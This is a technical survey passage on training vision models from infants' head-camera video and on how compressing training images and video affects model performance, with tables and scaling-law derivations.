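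*The BabyView dataset* (Long, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) contains 868 hours of video from 31 families with children aged five months to three years. That is about 28 hours per family, and the total equals about 87 days of a child's waking time. The camera is sharper than SAYCam's and has a taller field of view, so it shows both the faces above a child and the objects in the child's hands. The Bergelson Lab's *Video Files*, from the SEEDLingS project, cover 44 infants for about an hour a month over a year, roughly 0.3% of their waking time. Some infants refused to wear the cameras, so a parent wore one instead.

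These samples are not random. BabyView parents choose when to record and can delete anything, and the recordings leave out bathtime. In 24 of the 31 families, at least one parent has a graduate degree. The recordings are also more varied per hour than the days they come from, because they are spread over two years at a few hours a week.

### What is in view

Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith examined 72,000 head-camera images from 22 infants in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life* (2015). Faces were in view for 15 minutes of every waking hour for the youngest infants and 5 minutes for the oldest, who were 11 months old. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* reports that three people account for about 80% of the faces an infant sees in the first year.

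The objects children see are also unevenly distributed. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues ran an object detector on more than 3 million BabyView frames and found that a few categories, such as cups and chairs, dominated (*Characterizing the visual representation of objects from the child's view*, 2026). To measure repetition within categories, Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues identified every individual bottle, bowl, chair, cup, door, spoon, table and window in 11,549 images from 87 mealtimes of 14 infants (*A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, 2025). On average, an infant's most frequent object made up 48% of all appearances of its category, and the top three made up 78%. For tables, the top object alone made up 75%, which suggests that the same room also kept recurring.

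Blur is a smaller problem, at least with BabyView's newer camera, which corrects more for motion than SAYCam's. When Long and colleagues sampled 353 BabyView frames for hand-labelling, 20 (6%) were too blurred to use.

Speech rarely describes what the child is looking at. In *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) took the highest CLIP score between each utterance and the frames recorded during it, and counted scores of at least 0.24 as a close match. Across 19 English-speaking BabyView families, 12.6% of utterances reached that level, ranging from about 8% to 16% across families. LAION's filter for web images requires 0.28, so it would have discarded at least 87% of these utterances.

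The threshold has some support, because people who matched frames with utterances, choosing from four options each time, were right half the time when the score was about 0.25. But the measure misses objects that appear just before or after the words, and it gives high scores to picture books whose printed text an adult is reading aloud. The transcription software also got about a third of the words wrong.

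In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, Clerkin and Smith (2022) measured the same mismatch by hand for 40 early-learned nouns, using the mealtime recordings that Ramirez and colleagues later analysed. On average, an object was in view in 45% of meals but named in only 7%, and both happened in 5%. When someone said an object's name, the object appeared at some point in the same meal 74% of the time.

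### Recognising objects

Long and colleagues trained DINOv2 from scratch on frames from these recordings and tested the frozen network. For comparison, they used ImageNet and Ego4D, a large collection of video from cameras worn by adults.

| Training data | Hours | ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, COCO-Stuff (mIoU, %) | Depth error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.886 |
| SAYCam | 476 | 52.5 | 21.1 | 0.518 |
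| Half of BabyView | 430 | 52.2 | 22.0 | 0.526 |
| SAYCam and half of BabyView | 906 | 53.3 | 22.5 | 0.511 |
| SAYCam and all of BabyView | 1,344 | 53.3 | 22.8 | 0.505 |
| Ego4D | 3,670 | 54.4 | 23.8 | 0.525 |
| ImageNet | – | 77.6 | 34.7 | 0.456 |

SAYCam supplied about 8 million frames, almost six times as many pictures as ImageNet, but the network trained on it scored 25 points lower than one trained on ImageNet. Adding the second half of BabyView did not change ImageNet accuracy. BabyView's sharper pictures gave no clear advantage over SAYCam's, so image quality was probably not the reason for the low score. The child's viewpoint was probably not the reason either, since training on Ego4D, which adults recorded, gave only slightly better results.

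Long and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that DINOv2 would need more than 10 million hours of such video, about 2,700 years of waking life, to match people or to match training on ImageNet. The estimate extrapolates a fitted line thousands of times beyond the data, and toddlers could not name all of ImageNet's categories. It does show how little DINOv2 gains from more of the same footage. Long and colleagues also report that earlier models trained on children's video, including those of Orhan and Lake (2024), fell well short of models trained on curated images.

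### Learning words from one child

Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a model similar to CLIP on about 60 hours of S's recordings, pairing frames with what people said to the child. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, describe the data as 37,486 utterances and 600,285 frames, shown to the model in shuffled order up to 400 times. In the test, the model is given a word and four frames from S's video and must pick the frame that shows the named thing. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much data and repeated the work for all three SAYCam children. According to Jiang and colleagues, the findings held up.

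Critics object to training on the same two years of recordings 400 times, because a child experiences those years only once. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained on S's recordings in a single pass, in the order they were made. Their system, BabyCL, replays stored material and also learns from the frames without speech.

| Training | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 |
| Recorded order, no memory | 27.5 |
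| Recorded order with replay, as many updates as BabyCL | 36.4 |
| BabyCL | 43.4 |
| Shuffled, 400 passes | 57.3 |

The 14-point gap between the last two rows combines the effects of order and repetition, because replay revisited each item only about six times. BabyCL's memory could hold 60% of the video. When it could hold only 12%, BabyCL scored 38.5%, about a point above the simpler replay method.

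All the test frames come from S, the child whose video trained the model, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with S's toys and rooms.

### Learning how things move

The best results so far come from a model that learns from the same redundancy that hampers DINOv2. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) train a network to fill in a video frame from a random 10% of its patches and one complete frame from 150 to 450 milliseconds earlier. The complete frame shows what everything looks like, so the few visible patches of the later frame mainly add information about how things have moved.

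The researchers query the trained network by changing its input and comparing its predictions. To outline a cup, for example, they shift one patch of it and see which other pixels the network predicts will move too. The network never trains on labelled examples. The table gives results for the smaller of their two network sizes.

| Test | Trained on BabyView, 868 hours | Trained on varied video, about 7,000 hours | Best supervised model for the task |
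|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between two frames (%) | 61.6 | 71.3 | 62.5 |
| Judging which point is farther away (%) | 94.2 | 98.1 | 100 |
| Outlining objects (overlap, %) | 49.6 | 52.2 | 62.2 |

Training on eight times as much video, which was also far more varied, raised the score on the point-following test by 10 points and the scores on the other two tests by much less. The depth test has only 103 images, so the gap there is four answers.

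Aw and colleagues also trained a model on 132 hours of recordings from one child, aged 9 to 30 months. It performed about as well on most tasks as the model trained on all the children. They then trained on the same recordings in a single pass, in order of the child's age, shuffling the ten-second clips only within windows of five minutes, half an hour or a day. Performance stayed similar on every task. This fits what Han and colleagues found for depth and matching with one person's recordings. A single home probably has enough sliding cups and opening doors to teach how objects move, though it has far too few kinds of object to teach ImageNet's thousand categories, and the model doesn't learn the names of objects.

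The same footage gave much worse results with another method, V-JEPA 2. In one test, a hand moves one or two objects, and a prediction is correct if it is closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame. V-JEPA 2 scored 96% after training on its usual large video collection but 37% after training on BabyView. The model of Aw and colleagues scored 94% after training on BabyView. The two models' scores aren't strictly comparable because V-JEPA 2 predicts embeddings and the other model predicts pixels. But the wide gap suggests that the BabyView recordings contain the information needed for the test and that V-JEPA 2 failed to extract it.

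Training on children's recordings in order of age may help some models. Indiana University's *ModelVsBaby* describes how infants' views change slowly at first and fill with objects and actions as they learn to sit, reach and crawl. Jiang and colleagues report that Sheybani and colleagues (2023) found this order useful as a curriculum for training networks. In Aw and colleagues' experiments, age order did no harm but had no clear benefit.

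### What a head camera leaves out

A two-year-old has been awake for about 7,300 hours, more than eight times the 868 hours in BabyView. If a network learns little from BabyView, that is therefore weak evidence that a child's experience contains too little to learn from.

The camera also records more than the child looks at. About 80% of infants' and children's gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the head-camera image, according to work that Ramirez and colleagues cite, but that area can hold many objects. *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning* describes an eye-tracking study of toy play in which infants who heard an object's name tended to settle on one object instead of looking at many. The child may therefore learn about only one object in a cluttered frame. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) tests this idea with eye-tracking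 data from 38 toddlers and their caregivers. The researchers cropped training images around where the toddlers looked, compared them with crops at random positions, and concluded that toddlers' gaze behaviour supports this kind of learning.

Children also choose what to see. A child who wonders what is behind a box can walk round it, but a network trained on the recording gets only the views that child chose. The recording also leaves out the weight and texture the child feels when lifting the box.

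### The case for repetition

Infants between 6 and 12 months old can recognise new examples of a familiar category after seeing only a few others. Ramirez and colleagues cite a diary study by the psychologist Carolyn Mervis, whose son knew "duck" mainly from a toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. They propose that seeing the same few things repeatedly partly explains this ability.

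Their argument depends on how much a child's views of the same object vary. A child may see one cup upside down, on the floor, half hidden or in the dishwasher, so two images of it can differ more than images of two different cups. In the mealtime images, pictures of an infant's most frequent object included many near-matches and many very dissimilar pairs. The similar images formed dense clusters with links between them, a pattern the researchers call "lumpy".

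Ramirez and colleagues tested whether a learner benefits from seeing a few individuals many times and the rest only a few times. They built small training sets with six categories each, using either rendered 3D objects (about 600 images per category) or animal faces (250 per category). Lumpy sets had this uneven mix, while uniform sets spread the same number of images evenly over all the individuals. They trained three kinds of network from scratch with labels, then tested them on classifying individuals the networks had never seen. The lumpy sets gave better results in all six combinations of network and data, over 62 runs in total, though the researchers call the advantage small.

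Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, studied children and parents playing with 24 toys. The children's views of the toys were more diverse than the adults', and classifiers generalised better when their training data imitated the distribution of the children's views.

These results are compatible with the benefits of deduplication, because different views of a cup are not duplicates. The training sets were also very small. With a few hundred images per category, learning how one object looks from different viewpoints may help more than seeing another object once, and Ramirez and colleagues suggest that greater variety may help later in learning. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the uneven frequencies from that of the varied views, and none of its training images came from an infant's camera.

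## Experiments that compress the training images and video

The experiments described so far changed which images or frames a network is trained on. A developer short of storage can instead keep more of them by compressing each one. Whether this works depends on how much the lost detail hurts the network's performance.

Many early experiments trained networks on high-quality images and tested them on compressed ones. The results matter for uses such as a phone sending compressed photographs to a server, but they are a poor guide to whether compressed images are good enough to train on.

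### Mismatch and lost information

*Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images* (Katakol, Elbarashy and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways compression lowers a network's score. The first is a mismatch between training and test images. A network trained only on trees with visible leaves may not recognise a tree that compression has turned into a smooth green patch. The second is lost information. If compression has blurred a number plate, training cannot recover the digits.

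Fine-tuning gives a rough way to separate the two. Let $P(X,\theta)$ be the score of a model with parameters $\theta$ on test images $X$, let $\hat X$ be the same images after compression, and let $\theta^*$ be the parameters after further training on compressed images. Then

$$P(X,\theta) - P(\hat X,\theta) = [P(X,\theta) - P(\hat X,\theta^*)] + [P(\hat X,\theta^*) - P(\hat X,\theta)].$$

The first bracket is the loss that remains after fine-tuning, and the second is the loss that fine-tuning recovers. Better fine-tuning might recover more, so the first bracket can overstate how much information is gone.

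Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL on JPEG-compressed images before and after fine-tuning. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, compression lowered the score from 86.2 to 49.9, and fine-tuning raised it to 79.4, recovering 81% of the loss. On SEEDBench, a broader test, compression lowered the score from 73.8 to 60.6, and fine-tuning raised it only to 64.3, recovering 28% of the loss. Using a larger model did not consistently reduce the loss.

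### Retraining on compressed images

Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020) ran the most wide-ranging early study, *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*. They tested networks for five tasks on compressed images, then retrained each network on images compressed to the same level as the test images. The table shows the four tasks that use still images. Detection and pose estimation are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1.

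| Task | JPEG quality 95 | Quality 15, tests only | Quality 15, retrained | Quality 5, tests only | Quality 5, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection (mAP) | 0.703 | 0.545 | 0.647 | 0.187 | 0.559 |
| Human pose (mAP) | 0.711 | 0.413 | 0.654 | 0.098 | 0.454 |
| Segmentation (mIoU) | 0.454 | 0.338 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.374 |
| Depth (error, lower is better) | 0.0588 | 0.0599 | 0.0556 | 0.0749 | 0.0599 |

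At quality 5, which cut the storage for the segmentation images by about 95%, retraining on compressed images recovered 72% of the loss in object detection, so most of that loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. At quality 50, the detection score fell only from 0.703 to 0.666, or to 0.692 with retraining.

The error in depth estimation was 0.0502 after retraining at quality 50, lower than the 0.0588 at quality 95. Discarding detail is unlikely to have made depth so much easier to estimate. Poyser and colleagues did not retrain the networks at quality 95, so some of the improvement may come from retraining itself.

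The action recognition experiments used videos compressed with H.264 and two networks. One network takes single frames as input, and the other takes optical flow, which records how far each pixel has moved.

| CRF | Frames, tests only (%) | Frames, retrained (%) | Motion, tests only (%) | Motion, retrained (%) | Combined, tests only (%) | Combined, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 70.1 | 70.1 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
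| 25 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 44.9 | 39.7 | 73.6 | 71.8 |
| 30 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 37.4 | 34.3 | 72.2 | 70.6 |
| 40 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 39.0 | 9.3 | 70.9 | 67.1 |
| 50 | 44.2 | 62.5 | 15.3 | 6.7 | 41.5 | 56.2 |

The motion network failed even after retraining, and Poyser and colleagues concluded that it could hardly learn from compressed video. But accuracy fell by 25 points between CRF 23 and 25, a step that makes a file only about a fifth smaller, and then barely changed between CRF 25 and 40. A gradual loss of detail would not cause such a sudden drop, but a change in how the program computed the optical flow might. The result is therefore weak evidence that compression destroys motion information. Later experiments with robots and video question answering, described below, found no such drop.

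### Compressing only the training images

Poyser and colleagues retrained their networks on compressed images and tested them on compressed images too. But a self-driving car may send compressed video to the company that trains its network, while the network in the car can use clean images from the car's own cameras. Katakol and colleagues studied this case with the Cityscapes street scenes. They used a neural network to compress the training images to between 0.042 and 0.128 bits per pixel, against 24 bits uncompressed, and tested each network trained on them on both clean and compressed images. Small objects here are people, riders, bicycles, motorcycles, poles, traffic lights and traffic signs.

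| Bits per pixel in training | All classes, clean tests (mIoU, %) | All classes, compressed tests (mIoU, %) | Small objects, clean tests (mIoU, %) | Small objects, compressed tests (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.042 | 69.6 | 68.1 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| 0.061 | 72.8 | 70.9 | 66.7 | 61.8 |
| 0.089 | 72.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 64.5 |
| 0.128 | 75.6 | 75.1 | 69.4 | 67.4 |

Compressing the test images as well as the training images made the results worse, even though it removed the mismatch between them. Results for small objects fell the most, by 2 to 6 points. Katakol and colleagues explain that if compression erases a cyclist from one training picture, the network can still learn from thousands of others, but at test time it has to find the cyclist in the picture it is given.

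They also trained a second network to restore realistic texture to compressed images and applied it to the training set. At the lowest bitrate, this raised the average on clean tests from 69.6 to 72.0, even though the restoration network was trained on a different dataset. The score for small objects did not change, presumably because the network can add plausible texture, such as leaves on a tree, but cannot recover an object, such as a pedestrian, that compression has erased.

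The differences between neighbouring rows are unreliable. As quality increased, the score for trains, one of the 19 classes, went from 48 to 65, then 43, then 75. Swings this large can move the average by more than a point, which is enough to explain why 0.089 bits per pixel did slightly worse than 0.061.

### More images or better images

If storage is fixed, compressing each image makes room for more images. Mentzer and Montanari (2024), in *Scaling Training Data with Lossy Image Compression*, looked for the best balance. They propose that a model trained on $n$ images of $L$ bytes each and tested on uncompressed images has an error of about

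$$E(n,L) \approx E^* + A\,n^{-\alpha} + B\,L^{-\beta}.$$

$E^*$ is the lowest error the model can reach on the task. The next term is the error from having too few images, and the last is the error from compressing them.

To fit the formula, they trained networks on training sets of five sizes, at six levels of compression in JPEG XL, a newer format than JPEG. The tasks were to classify photographs of food into 101 dishes, segment street scenes, and detect small objects in aerial photographs. The last two columns show what the exponents mean.

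| Task | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Reduction in the $n$ term from twice as many images | Reduction in the $L$ term from twice as many bytes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food classification | 0.33 | 1.06 | 20% | 52% |
| Street segmentation | 0.59 | 1.6 | 34% | 67% |
| Aerial detection | 0.09 | 1.7 | 6% | 69% |

In all three tasks, the error from compression falls quickly as image files get larger, while the error from having too few images falls slowly as more images are added. Once images are reasonably clear, extra bytes are therefore better used for more images.

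The best balance follows from a short calculation. With total storage $s = nL$, replace $n$ by $s/L$ and set the derivative with respect to $L$ to zero:

$$\alpha A\,s^{-\alpha}L^{\alpha-1} = \beta B\,L^{-\beta-1}.$$

Solving for $L$ gives

$$L_* = C\,s^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad n_* = \frac{1}{C}\,s^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad C = \left(\frac{\beta B}{\alpha A}\right)^{1/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

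The best number of images and the best file size per image both grow with storage, but at different rates. For food classification, a developer with twice the storage should keep about 70% more images and make each file about 18% larger. The part of the error above $E^*$ shrinks as $s^{-\nu}$, where $s$ is the storage and $1/\nu = 1/\alpha + 1/\beta$. For food, $\nu$ is about 0.25, so halving that part of the error takes about 16 times as much storage.

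### The food photographs, worked through

The largest storage budget for the food photographs was 727 MB. An original takes 42.8 kB, so about 17,000 fit. The formula recommends 53,700 images of 13.5 kB each. With the fitted values $A = 6.7$, $B = 1{,}400$ and $E^* = 0$, the predicted errors are:

| Choice | Error from too few images | Error from compression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17,000 originals | $6.7 \times 17{,}000^{-0.33} = 26.9\%$ | $1{,}400 \times 42{,}800^{-1.06} = 1.7\%$ | 29% |
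| 53,700 compressed | $6.7 \times 53{,}700^{-0.33} = 18.4\%$ | $1{,}400 \times 13{,}500^{-1.06} = 5.9\%$ | 24% |

Compression adds about 4 points of error, but the extra images remove more than 8. At half or twice the recommended size per image, the formula predicts an error only 2 to 3 points higher, which is still lower than with the originals.

Mentzer and Montanari then trained three models at each budget to check the predictions. Models trained on the recommended mix did clearly better than models trained on as many originals as would fit. Models trained on data compressed at a fixed level usually did as well as those trained on the mix or slightly worse, but still better than those trained on originals. The difference was much larger for the other two tasks because their originals were losslessly compressed files.

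| Task | Largest budget | Originals that fit | Recommended number | Recommended size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food classification | 727 MB | 17,000 of 42.8 kB | 53,700 | 13.5 kB |
| Street segmentation | 120 MB | 70 of 1.7 MB | 2,725 | 44 kB |
| Aerial detection | 420 MB | 1,240 of 338 kB | 27,200 | 15.4 kB |

These gains are per byte, and some of them required more compute. Every food model trained for ten epochs, so the model with 53,700 images received about three times as many updates as the one with 17,000. The street networks all trained for 80,000 updates, so extra updates do not explain their gain. The formula also does not include the work of labeling 53,700 photographs instead of 17,000.

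The food and street networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they had already learned edges and textures from better pictures. The largest food set was only five times the size of the smallest. The fit therefore can't establish what would happen to a self-supervised network trained from scratch on a billion compressed images.

### Where the formula comes from

Mentzer and Montanari also derive the formula from a simplified model of images. Like wavelets, the model describes an image as a coarse version plus layers of increasingly fine detail. Layer $\ell$ has $q^\ell$ coefficients, each with variance of about $p^{-\ell}$, because natural images contain less energy at finer scales. The learner has to predict a number that is a linear function of the coefficients plus noise. Finer layers matter less to the answer, so the squared weights of layer $\ell$ add up to about $r^\ell$, with $r$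 below 1.

Compression keeps the layers up to $m$ and drops the rest, so the size $L$ is proportional to $q^m$. Each dropped layer would have contributed about $(r/p)^\ell$ to the prediction. The sum of these contributions is proportional to $(r/p)^m$, and rewriting that in terms of $L$ gives

$$L^{-\beta}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\ln(p/r)}{\ln q}.$$

If the answer depends more on fine detail, $r$ is larger and $\beta$ is smaller, so the error from compression decreases more slowly as images get bigger.

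The error from having too few images arises because the learner has to estimate a weight for every coefficient it keeps. With $n$ examples it can estimate the weights of the coarse layers, where the signal is strong, but not those of the finest. For ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights, the exponent is

$$\alpha = \frac{2\ln p}{2\ln p + \ln q}.$$

Mentzer and Montanari simulated the model with $q = 2$, $p = 2.1$ and $r = 0.99$. The formulas give $\alpha \approx 0.68$ and $\beta \approx 1.08$, while a curve fitted to the simulation gave 0.45 and 1.02. The $\alpha$ values probably differ because the theorem requires $rp$ to be below 1, and here it is about 2.1. Without that condition, balancing the same two sources of error gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.52, closer to the fitted value.

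### Mixed levels of compression

Mentzer and Montanari also spread the images evenly over a range of compression levels, keeping the same images and the same total storage. On the food photographs, this gave a small but consistent improvement over compressing every image equally. On the street scenes, the results were noisier and showed no clear advantage.

They also tested the networks trained at each of the six levels on test images at all six. Accuracy was usually highest when the two levels matched. It dropped most when networks trained on lightly compressed images were tested on heavily compressed ones, and it varied less across tests for networks trained on more compressed images. A developer who does not know the quality of the images a model will process therefore has a reason to include some compressed images in training, even when storage is plentiful.

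### Robot and video-language training

Video can be compressed more than still images. Song and colleagues, who measured how much storage prediction between frames saves, also tested whether training on the smaller files produces worse models. They fine-tuned two pretrained robot models on recordings of 40 tasks in LIBERO, a robot simulator. One model, $\pi_{0.5}$, turns images and instructions into actions. The other, OpenWAM, also predicts future video. The original recordings were lossless PNG images. After fine-tuning, each model made 2,000 attempts at the tasks.

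| Format of training images | Compression relative to PNG | $\pi_{0.5}$, success (%) | OpenWAM, success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG | 1 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| H.265, CRF 18 | 30 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| H.265, CRF 28 | 101 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| H.265, CRF 38 | 292 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| H.265, CRF 48 | 644 | 69.0 | 72.0 |
| H.264, CRF 28 | 92 | 97.0 | 98.6 |
| H.264, CRF 38 | 249 | 85.6 | 86.4 |

Compressing the training images about 100-fold with H.265, from about 64 kB to roughly 630 bytes per image, did not make either model significantly worse. For $\pi_{0.5}$, the 95% confidence interval for the change in success runs from −0.8 to +1.2 points, so any loss is probably small. The same calculation for H.264 at CRF 28 gives a barely significant loss of 1.0 point, which could be chance given the number of comparisons. At stronger settings the losses are clear, and they are much smaller with H.265 than with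 H.264.

These intervals account for chance variation across the 2,000 attempts but not across training runs, since the table gives one result per setting. Simulated images also have no camera noise, and both models were pretrained on other data. *V-CAGE* (2026) adds support from four manipulation tasks, again with $\pi_{0.5}$. Success rates with heavily compressed and raw training video were 52% and 54% on the first task, 50% and 54% on the second, 100% and 100% on the third, and 28% and 25% on the fourth. The robot planner in *H-JEPA* also showed no measurable loss when trained on a copy about 45 times smaller than the raw data.

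Song and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small vision-language model, for video question answering on 21,437 videos and tested it on the 3,800 questions of MVBench. The original videos were already compressed with H.264, so further compression had less to remove.

| Format of training videos | Compression relative to the original H.264 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original H.264 | 1 | 65.9 |
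| JPEG, quality 80 | 0.1 (about 9 times larger) | 66.0 |
| H.265, CRF 18 | 0.9 (slightly larger) | 65.9 |
| H.265, CRF 28 | 2.7 | 66.0 |
| H.265, CRF 38 | 8.1 | 65.8 |
| H.265, CRF 48 | 18.6 | 64.0 |

An eightfold reduction had no measurable effect. Song and colleagues suggest that moderate compression may help a little by making the training videos look more like the test videos. However, they do not give the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. If it was already close to 64%, the model had little to learn from these videos at any quality, and the test could not have detected much harm from compression.

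### The cost of decoding

Reading scattered frames from compressed video is slow because the decoder must also rebuild the frames they depend on. Ordinary software rebuilds even more, decoding every frame from the last stand-alone frame up to the requested one.

Song and colleagues calculated how many frames a decoder must rebuild when a training program requests ten frames, spaced 30 apart, from video with a stand-alone frame every 32 frames. An ordinary decoder rebuilds 16.4 frames for each one requested, while a decoder that reads the references between frames in advance and skips all unneeded frames rebuilds 5.0. The remaining excess comes from how the encoder arranged the references.

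To reduce the number of rebuilt frames further, they encoded the video so that every frame between two stand-alone frames refers only to those two. Recovering one frame then requires rebuilding at most three, and recovering $K$ frames from the same interval requires rebuilding $K+2$. For the ten widely spaced frames, this lowers the number of rebuilt frames per requested frame to 2.0.

The experiment measured how long it took to load a batch of eight recordings, with ten frames from each camera, over a network from remote storage. The random frames came from a window of 100.

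| Storage and decoder | Ten consecutive frames (ms) | Ten random frames (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Original H.264, ordinary decoder (PyAV) | 337 | 594 |
| Original H.264, skipping unneeded frames | 227 | 298 |
| JPEG images | 251 | 249 |
| AV1, every second frame stand-alone | 170 | 185 |
| H.265, new arrangement | 118 | 141 |

JPEG images can be decoded without other frames, but they took longer to load than the rearranged video because they are ten times larger and are sent over the network. With the connection limited to 100 MiB a second, the H.265 version loaded at 10.8 recordings a second, AV1 at 4.4 and JPEG at 1.1. The measurements exclude the model's computation time, so faster loading speeds up training only if the model would otherwise be waiting for data.

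In streaming training, a program that reads every frame in recorded order decodes each one once, so no decoding is wasted. A program that keeps one frame in 16, as StreamMAE did, may still have to decode frames that it discards.

### Training on learned codes

JPEG and H.265 discard information that people are unlikely to notice losing, but a network may need some of it. In *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision*, Zheng, Salamah and colleagues (2026) kept the JPEG procedure but learned quantisation divisors that shrink the files while keeping a fixed, pretrained network accurate. At equal file size, accuracy was up to 11.6% higher than with standard JPEG, and at equal accuracy the files were up to 80% smaller.

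For video, *A Preprocessing Framework for Video Machine Vision under Compression* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) kept the encoder unchanged and trained a small network to alter the video before encoding. Across six action-recognition networks, this cut the bitrate needed for a given accuracy by 12% to 19%. Fine-tuning the recognition network on compressed video instead cut it by only about 5%. Both studies compressed the images or video that a trained network interprets, so they suggest better ways to store training data but do not test them.

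Other researchers store tokens instead of pixels. *SeiT* (2023) describes training on these tokens, which are numbers that a pretrained network picks from a fixed list of codes to represent patches of a picture.

| Form of the ImageNet training set | Total size | Average per image |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed pixels | 1,471 GB | 1.14 MB |
| JPEG | 140 GB | 109 kB |
| Tokens, two bytes each | 2.5 GB | 2.0 kB |
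| Tokens, Huffman coding | about 1.4 GB | 1.11 kB |

Huffman coding gives frequent tokens shorter codes, and here it comes within about 3% of the smallest size that the token frequencies allow. The final set takes about 1% of the space of the JPEG files. A classifier trained on tokens also skips JPEG decoding, but it can't tell two breeds of bird apart if the network that made the tokens gives both breeds the same ones.

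Many image generators learn from similar codes called latents, which an autoencoder computes before training begins. *Pathology Image Compression with Pre-trained Autoencoders* (2025) reports that autoencoders made for such generators also compress microscope images of tissue better than JPEG. But detail that the autoencoder loses is also lost to the generator. Such losses also limited the scores on the artificial videos with moving letters.

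### Generators that learn the artefacts

Besides watermarks, image generators learn to reproduce compression artefacts, such as the faint grid that JPEG's 8 by 8 pixel blocks leave in a picture. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) found this grid in images generated by two diffusion models trained on bedroom photographs, all saved at JPEG quality 75. Models of the same types trained on ImageNet, where the grid is barely visible, did not produce it.

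One remedy is to include compression in the generator's training. *Blur, Noise, and Compression Robust Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) trains a generator alongside a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from training images. A simulated JPEG step compresses each generated image before it reaches the second network, so the generator can match compressed training images without producing the artefacts itself.

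Diffusion models can also make use of degraded pictures because their training already adds noise. A diffusion model learns to remove noise of every strength, from faint grain to almost complete static. It learns the layout of a scene at high noise and the fine detail at low noise. Strong noise hides the difference between a clean picture and a degraded one, so Daras, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient Diffusion Omni*, used degraded pictures only at high noise. They decided how much noise was enough by training a classifier to tell noisy clean pictures from noisy degraded ones and finding the noise level at which it no longer could.

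One experiment blurred 90% of the images in CIFAR-10 and trained generators on the result. The generators were scored by FID, which measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. Discarding the blurred images gave an FID of 8.8. With the strongest blur, treating the blurred images as clean raised the FID to 45.3, while using them only at high noise lowered it to 6.2. With the next strongest blur, the two methods gave 28.3 and 6.0. With the mildest blur, treating the blurred images as clean lowered the FID to 2.5.

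A similar experiment with JPEG compression gave similar results. The method suits blur and compression because both mainly remove fine detail. It works less well for faded colours or fog, which change the overall appearance of a picture and stay visible under much stronger noise.

### When the discarded detail is the signal

Software that detects AI-generated images often relies on faint patterns that people don't notice and that compression removes. *Detection, Attribution and Localization of GAN Generated Images* (2020) evaluates a detector trained and tested at different JPEG qualities.

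| Test images | Trained at quality 75 (%) | Trained at quality 85 (%) | Trained at quality 90 (%) | Trained without compression (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 75 | 77.4 | 74.5 | 71.0 | 66.1 |
| Quality 85 | 82.1 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 72.1 |
| Quality 90 | 83.1 | 86.9 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| No compression | 92.0 | 93.9 | 94.2 | 97.0 |

Compressing the test images to quality 75 lowered accuracy by 31 points, and training at the same quality recovered only 11 of them. Compression to that quality barely affected object detection. Compressing only the training images was much less harmful, and a detector trained at quality 75 still reached 92.0% on uncompressed images.

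If the real images in a training set are JPEG files and the generated ones are not, a detector of generated images can learn to recognise JPEG compression instead. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) therefore trained its detectors only on images within a limited range of JPEG quality.

Detecting forged video raises the same problem, because social platforms compress what users upload. Aliyev and Rustamov (2026), in *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result*, measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a forged video above a genuine one. The AUC of three published detectors fell by 12.8, 13.2 and 21.9 points when the compression increased from CRF 23 to CRF 40.

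Aliyev and Rustamov also trained a plain image network on videos compressed with H.264, and on JPEG copies of the same frames with the same average pixel error. At CRF 40, training on H.264 gave an AUC 7.5 points higher than training on the JPEG copies. Including strongly compressed examples in the training set added another 1.9 points. The networks therefore seem to learn the traces that each encoder leaves, so a different kind of compression with the same pixel error is a poor substitute. They tested only older types of forgery and only video that had been compressed once, whereas a video shared across several platforms may be compressed many times.

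Reading text depends on fine detail too. Zhang, Xu and colleagues also tested codecs that store very little data and use a generative model to redraw the rest. One of these, StableCodec, lowered the SEEDBench score of a 7-billion-parameter model by an average of 4.5 points, compared with 18 for JPEG. On OCRBench, a 1,000-image test of reading, the average loss was 662 points with StableCodec and 335 with JPEG. The codecs covered different ranges of file size, so these figures don't compare them at equal storage. They do show that a compressed picture of a street can still look convincing when its signs are illegible.

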